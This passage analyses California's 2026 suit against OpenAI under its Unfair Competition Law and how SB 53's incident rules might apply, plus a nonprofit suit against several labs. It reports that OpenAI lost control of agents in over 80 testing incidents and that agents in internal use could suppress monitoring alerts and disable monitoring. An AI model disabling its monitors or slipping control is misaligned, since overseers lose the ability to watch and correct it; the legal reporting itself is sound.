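California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the hack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

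California's reported grounds for suing OpenAI are older and broader than SB 53, and neither requires 50 casualties or a developer's violation of its own safety framework. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance.

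They also give the state remedies that SB 53's penalty section lacks. Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the conduct. The penalties are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing 27. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one violation for each customer who had read a misleading statement, the total could be far larger.

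OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the hack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. Both sides' accounts come from Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

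One allegation comes closer to falling under SB 53's incident rules than the hack does. Bonta noted that in early October OpenAI reported finding that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this by deceiving the company during ordinary work, the only condition still in doubt would be whether the behaviour showed materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have reported it to the state, but the public wouldn't know, because the reports are confidential and the Office of Emergency Services' first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027.

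Private groups have also gone to court. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that this suit, too, relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so the nonprofits couldn't have sued for them.

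The nonprofits might be able to use SB 53 indirectly. California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, and the state's courts have sometimes let private plaintiffs base such a claim on a law they couldn't enforce directly. A plaintiff would have to show that it had lost money or property and that the developer had broken a duty in SB 53. Since the act doesn't prohibit building a dangerous model, the nonprofits would still have to find a false statement, a missing report or a broken promise in a company's framework.
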